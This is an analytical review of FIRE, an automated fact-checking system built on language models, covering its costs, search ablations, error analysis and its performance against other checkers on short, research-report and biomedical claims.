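Xie and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini is 766 times cheaper than o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and only slightly worse. That figure leaves out the cost of searches. With searches included, o1-preview cost $146.46 and GPT-4o-mini cost $0.63, a factor of about 230. Their conclusion still holds, because the extra $146 bought about ten more correct verdicts on true claims and one or two more on false ones.

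Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 17 more of the 159 false claims than GPT-4o-mini did, at a total cost of $14.84, but it also rejected more than 20 additional true claims. The two small open models were less accurate than GPT-4o-mini and cost more to run. Xie and colleagues rented a graphics processor for them at $0.79 an hour, so LLaMA's $3.95 bill corresponds to five hours of rental.

Xie and colleagues also say that moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raises model costs by a factor of 16.7 on average. That figure is the ratio of the total costs for all four systems in the main experiment. For FIRE alone, the factor is about 24.

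### FIRE without searches

Xie and colleagues also ran FIRE with its search tool turned off, so that the model had to judge every item from its internal knowledge. The table gives F1 on false items:

| System | Model | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| FIRE without searches | GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
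| SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| FIRE without searches | GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Searching clearly helped GPT-4o only on FacTool-QA, where it raised the number of false claims found from about 30 to about 40. On the other two sets, GPT-4o scored slightly higher without searches. GPT-4o-mini, which has less stored knowledge, gained from searching on all three. Across all 559 items, searches removed about 9 of GPT-4o's 125 mistakes and 20 of GPT-4o-mini's 153.

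Earlier results on the same data are similar. Chern and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged 79.8 percent of the FacTool-QA claims correctly with no outside help and 84.1 percent when it ran FacTool's searches. Chen and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 detected false answers among FELM's world-knowledge answers. It had an F1 of 0.50 with a plain prompt and 0.61 when asked to reason first. It also scored 0.61 when given text from the annotators' reference pages. FIRE, using the newer GPT-4o with web search available, reached 0.63 on what seem to be the same answers.

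These test sets therefore mostly measure how well a model can judge fairly familiar facts from memory. FacTool-QA and FELM-WK both draw some of their questions from Quora and from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions about popular misconceptions, and a model trained in 2024 could have read a lot about those topics. Xie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and ask for test sets with rarer and more complex claims.

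The savings also depend on these claims being familiar. On obscure claims, FIRE should search more and save less, unless the model is wrongly confident. In that case, FIRE would stay cheap but become less accurate.

### What went wrong in 135 cases

Xie and colleagues went through 135 of FIRE's mistakes by hand. They don't say which model FIRE was using, but the error counts per test set (66 on FELM-WK, 45 on FacTool-QA and 24 on BingCheck) fit GPT-4o-mini and not GPT-4o.

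| Cause | Mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the test set | 44 | An item consists only of the name "Elvis Presley" |
| Missing or wrong knowledge | 50 | A search result put the number of mammal species in the Amazon at more than 430, when the correct number is 427 |
| Poor reasoning | 26 | The model treated "Word-Cross Puzzle" and "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" as different things |
| Debatable claim | 15 | Japanese immigrants brought fortune cookies to San Francisco |

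Of the 44 faults, 11 are labels that Xie and colleagues think are wrong. One is a label of "false" for the claim that buying local food in season can reduce transport emissions. The other 33 are items that are vague, subjective or not claims.

The 50 knowledge mistakes are the most relevant to FIRE's design. In 16 of them, the model relied on a false belief from its training, and 4 needed specialist scientific knowledge. In some of the remaining 30, the search results were wrong or covered only part of a long claim. In others, the model had no search results and made the mistake on its own. Xie and colleagues don't split these 30 any further, so readers can't tell how many of FIRE's mistakes one more search would have prevented. That number would be the best measure of how much accuracy FIRE gives up to save money.

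Faulty and debatable items account for 59 of the 135 mistakes, while FIRE and SAFE differ by only about 15 mistakes when both use GPT-4o-mini. Small differences in their scores therefore mean little. Removing the 59 items wouldn't make the ranking fair, because Xie and colleagues examined only items that FIRE got wrong. Items where FIRE agreed with a wrong label would still count as successes. Xie told MBZUAI that tuning a system to score higher on data with wrong labels would overfit it to the test set without making it better in the real world.

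## Does FIRE hold up in other groups' tests and on harder claims?

Other research groups have mostly tested FIRE to compare it with a new system of their own, so they had little reason to get the best results from it. It usually scores slightly lower than the new system on short claims like those in the original tests, and does much worse on sentences from research reports.

### Similar claims

Hong, Luo and Wan (2025) compared FIRE with three older checkers and their own system, EMULATE, all on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. EMULATE imitates how a person might look something up. Separate prompts write search queries, rank the results by relevance and credibility, judge whether a web page adds anything useful, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. EMULATE reads the web pages, while FIRE reads only snippets.

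FIRE had the second-highest macro-F1 on all three test sets, ahead of FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and SAFE. The numbers of mistakes in this table are estimates based on the published recall scores:

| Test set | System | Macro-F1 | False claims missed | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA (233 claims) | FIRE | 0.78 | 18 | 21 |
| FacTool-QA (233 claims) | EMULATE | 0.80 | 20 | 14 |
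| BingCheck (202 claims) | FIRE | 0.76 | 13 | 21 |
| BingCheck (202 claims) | EMULATE | 0.81 | 16 | 6 |
| Factcheck-Bench (631 claims) | FIRE | 0.78 | 30 | 90 |
| Factcheck-Bench (631 claims) | EMULATE | 0.80 | 45 | 52 |

EMULATE made about 40 fewer mistakes in total than FIRE, but it missed about 20 more false claims. FIRE would be better for someone who wants to catch false claims and doesn't mind a lot of false alarms.

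FIRE is probably much cheaper too, although Hong and colleagues give no costs. EMULATE always searches before it judges a claim, and even the easiest claim needs six model calls, one search and one web page. FIRE can finish after one model call.

Cao, He and colleagues (2026), in *MERMAID*, also report small gains over FIRE. With GPT-4o, their system MERMAID had a macro-F1 of 0.80 on FacTool-QA, compared with 0.77 for FIRE, and 0.77 on both BingCheck and Factcheck-Bench, compared with 0.76. Even this lead depends on whose figures for FIRE one uses. Xie and colleagues had published F1 scores on false claims for FIRE with GPT-4o of 0.68 on FacTool-QA, 0.68 on BingCheck and 0.66 on Factcheck-Bench. MERMAID scored 0.68, 0.65 and 0.65, so it was no better at finding false claims, though the BingCheck samples may differ.

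MERMAID has an evidence memory similar to the memory bank that Xie and colleagues left for future work. After checking each claim, the program files the evidence under the people, places and things the claim mentions. When a later claim mentions one of them, the program gives the model the most relevant stored sentences before it starts searching.

With GPT-5-mini, MERMAID's memory cut searches and other tool calls across five test sets by 48.5 percent, from 1,840 to 948, and macro-F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.06. These figures compare MERMAID with and without its memory, so they don't show whether it searches less than FIRE. The saving was largest on BingCheck (from 159 calls to 38) and smallest on SciFact, a set of scientific claims (from 342 to 253), probably because the SciFact claims had less in common. FIRE would likely benefit from a memory when checking a long answer, since claims from one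 answer tend to cover the same few subjects.

### Doubtful labels

Wrong labels in the test sets could easily account for differences of 0.01 to 0.03 between systems. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 166 cases in the three sets above where the verdict from MERMAID with GPT-5-mini differed from the label. They judged the verdict correct in just over half and the label correct in about a third, and couldn't settle the rest.

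Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, found much the same in Factcheck-Bench. They ran their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, on 200 of the claims, and it disagreed with the label on 36. After re-examining the disputed claims, they raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 82 to 93 percent. For example, they rejected the label "false" for the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy.

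The 93 percent is a rough figure. An appendix to the same paper attributes 32 of the 36 disagreements to doubtful labels, which would raise the figure to 98 percent. The audit could only raise the score, because Huang and colleagues did not re-examine claims where their checker agreed with the label. Even the lower figure implies that about one label in nine is wrong or debatable.

### Claims from research reports

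Huang and colleagues built their checker for a harder task, verifying reports written by "deep research" tools. These tools search the web and write long reports with many technical claims, and a single claim can take an expert hours to verify. Their test set, DeepFact-Bench, has 621 sentences from 15 of these reports, on subjects such as control theory, public health and education. A sentence counts as supported only if good sources back every part of it.

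All the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1. The share of unsupported sentences that each one caught is an estimate from the other published scores:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 77% | Not given |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | 61% | Not given |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% | Not given |
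| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | 59% | Not given |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 89% | 57% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 77% | $1.16 |

FIRE was the most accurate of the four checkers that rely on snippets, but a program that accepted every sentence would have been right about as often, because about 60 percent of the sentences are supported. SAFE caught more of the unsupported sentences than FIRE did, but it also wrongly rejected more of the supported ones.

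Snippets are often enough to check a date or a capital city, but they work poorly for these sentences. One report shown in the paper states that 37.5 percent of the studies in a 2021 systematic review relied on surveys and questionnaires. A search might well find the review, but the percentage could be deep in the text or in a table. Other sentences combine findings from several parts of a paper, so no single passage confirms them. Huang and colleagues observed that checkers of this type often default to "unsupported" when they can't find the evidence.

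DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context. It then writes up to five queries, summarises the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can repeat the process once. It processes about 517,000 input tokens per sentence, so checking 100 sentences costs about $116. FIRE with GPT-4o cost less than a cent per item in Xie and colleagues' tests. DeepFact-Eval costs over 80 percent less when it checks ten related sentences together, and is still far more accurate than FIRE.

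Snippets may not explain all of FIRE's low score. Huang and colleagues split each sentence into atomic claims, ran FIRE on each one and rejected the sentence if any claim failed. In the EMULATE tests, FIRE accepted 87 percent of true claims on BingCheck. At that rate, it would accept a correct sentence containing four claims only 57 percent of the time (0.87⁴), if its mistakes were independent. That is close to the 58 percent it managed here, although four claims per sentence is a guess.

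The labels may also favour DeepFact-Eval. Doctoral-level specialists working alone correctly labelled only 60.8 percent of hidden test sentences with known answers. They then reviewed verdicts and arguments from AI checkers over three rounds and changed their labels when the arguments convinced them, which raised their accuracy to 90.9 percent. DeepFact-Eval supplied the arguments in two of those rounds, so some of its lead could come from labels that its own arguments influenced.

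### Biomedical claims

FIRE did better in the biomedical tests by Wang and colleagues, even though it used Google and most of its rivals searched PubMed, the main database of medical research. With GPT-5.2, it had the highest accuracy on both test sets, scoring 82.7 percent on SciFact and 74.0 percent on HealthFC, a set of health questions rewritten as statements. BioCheck Agent, the researchers' own system, came second with 81.2 and 72.5 percent. The percentages fit test sets of 191 and 327 claims, so FIRE's lead was only three claims on SciFact and five on HealthFC.

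The scoring also helped FIRE. Wang and colleagues kept only claims labelled supported or refuted. FIRE had to choose one of those labels, while the other methods could also answer "not enough information", which always counted as a mistake. Declining to answer lowers F1 less than it lowers accuracy, and by macro-F1 FIRE came fourth out of five on SciFact and second on HealthFC.

Searching seems to have helped more here than on the familiar claims in the original tests. Without search, GPT-5.2 got 66.5 percent right on SciFact and 60.9 percent on HealthFC, well below FIRE. But the version without search could also decline to answer, so the gap overstates the value of searching.

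Training improved accuracy more than using a bigger model did. FIRE scored 81.2 and 71.9 percent on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, about two points less than with GPT-5.2. Training raised BioCheck Agent's scores on the same model from 80.1 to 90.1 percent and from 70.3 to 77.4 percent. It rewarded correct verdicts, relevant evidence and well-constructed search queries, and penalised made-up citations. It didn't reward searching less, so it didn't address cost. The gain was smaller on HealthFC, probably because all the training examples came from SciFact.

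### Letting the model choose when to search

The systems in these comparisons differ in much more than how they decide to search. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* isolates that decision better, because it used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout and changed only how the model got its evidence. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims from fact-checking websites, and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

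| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct out of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| One round of retrieval | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| FIRE-style, up to two rounds | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |
| Correct evidence from the dataset | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

When the model could trigger a second round, it judged six more claims correctly on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck. The samples are so small that each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, so these results don't show whether the second round helps.

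The difference between no evidence and retrieved evidence is much larger. On AVeriTeC, the model got more than twice as many claims right from its internal knowledge as it did with one round of retrieval. Some of the published fact-checks may have been in its training data. The retrieval was also crude, matching keywords in a fixed collection and returning three passages. Given irrelevant passages, a model may answer that there isn't enough information even when it would have been right without them.

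The agent had to read those three passages before deciding anything, whereas the real FIRE could have judged many of these claims from internal knowledge and avoided the bad passages. This test therefore probably understates how well FIRE would do on AVeriTeC. But skipping the search is not always safer. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, retrieved evidence raised accuracy on AVeriTeC by 21.6 points and lowered it on ClimateCheck by 24.4.

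Pavlíček and colleagues had found no consistent gain from extra searches when the evidence was easy to find. They repeated the comparison with much larger collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. The accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the methods that could search again made up the loss. The simplest of these methods asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, which fact is missing. In a rerun under steadier conditions, it gained one to four points but used more than twice as many model calls. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, a more elaborate agent that chose its own search tools got 54.2 percent right with almost nine model calls per claim, compared with 55.7 percent for a single search.

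These results are compatible with FIRE's savings because the comparisons use different baselines. Pavlíček and colleagues began with one search for every claim and measured what more searching added. FIRE's savings come from running fewer searches than SAFE's fixed five, and often none. Pavlíček and colleagues also used a small open model with 9 billion parameters and wrote their own search methods, which they say are not reproductions of published systems.

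Their results do suggest a tougher comparison for FIRE: a checker that runs exactly one search for every claim. Xie and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. FIRE with GPT-4o averaged about one search per item in the original tests, so such a checker would have cost the same in searches. If it were as accurate as FIRE, choosing when to search would add little with GPT-4o, though it would still save money with GPT-4o-mini, which averaged about 0.3 searches per item.

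### Only two verdicts

FIRE has no label for claims whose evidence is missing or mixed. Most of the tests above don't show this weakness, because the researchers removed claims without a clear answer. The exception is DeepFact-Bench, where Huang and colleagues list "not enough evidence" as one of FIRE's possible labels, so they presumably changed the prompt.

One of the biomedical claims, which the dataset labels as supported, is that azo food dyes cause attention deficit disorder and hyperactivity in children. BioCheck Agent cited several studies, including a meta-analysis that found a small effect on hyperactivity and a trial with 130 children in Hong Kong that found no significant effect. A reader who saw only "True" or "False" wouldn't know that the studies disagree.

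Adding a third label, "not enough information", creates new mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence on 215 claims that the datasets label as either supported or refuted. Depending on the model, between 17 and 82 of these claims received the third label. Some of these labels came from automatic rules that overrode the model's verdict, but most came from the models themselves.

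The opposite mistake was common when the collection was large. The correct answer for 65 Wikipedia claims was "not enough information". After a single search, the checker got 49 of them right with the small collections but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, where it nearly always gave a definite verdict on the rest, apparently because it could find pages on the same subject. FIRE searches the whole web, where almost any claim brings up something related, so it might rarely use a third label even if its prompt offered one.
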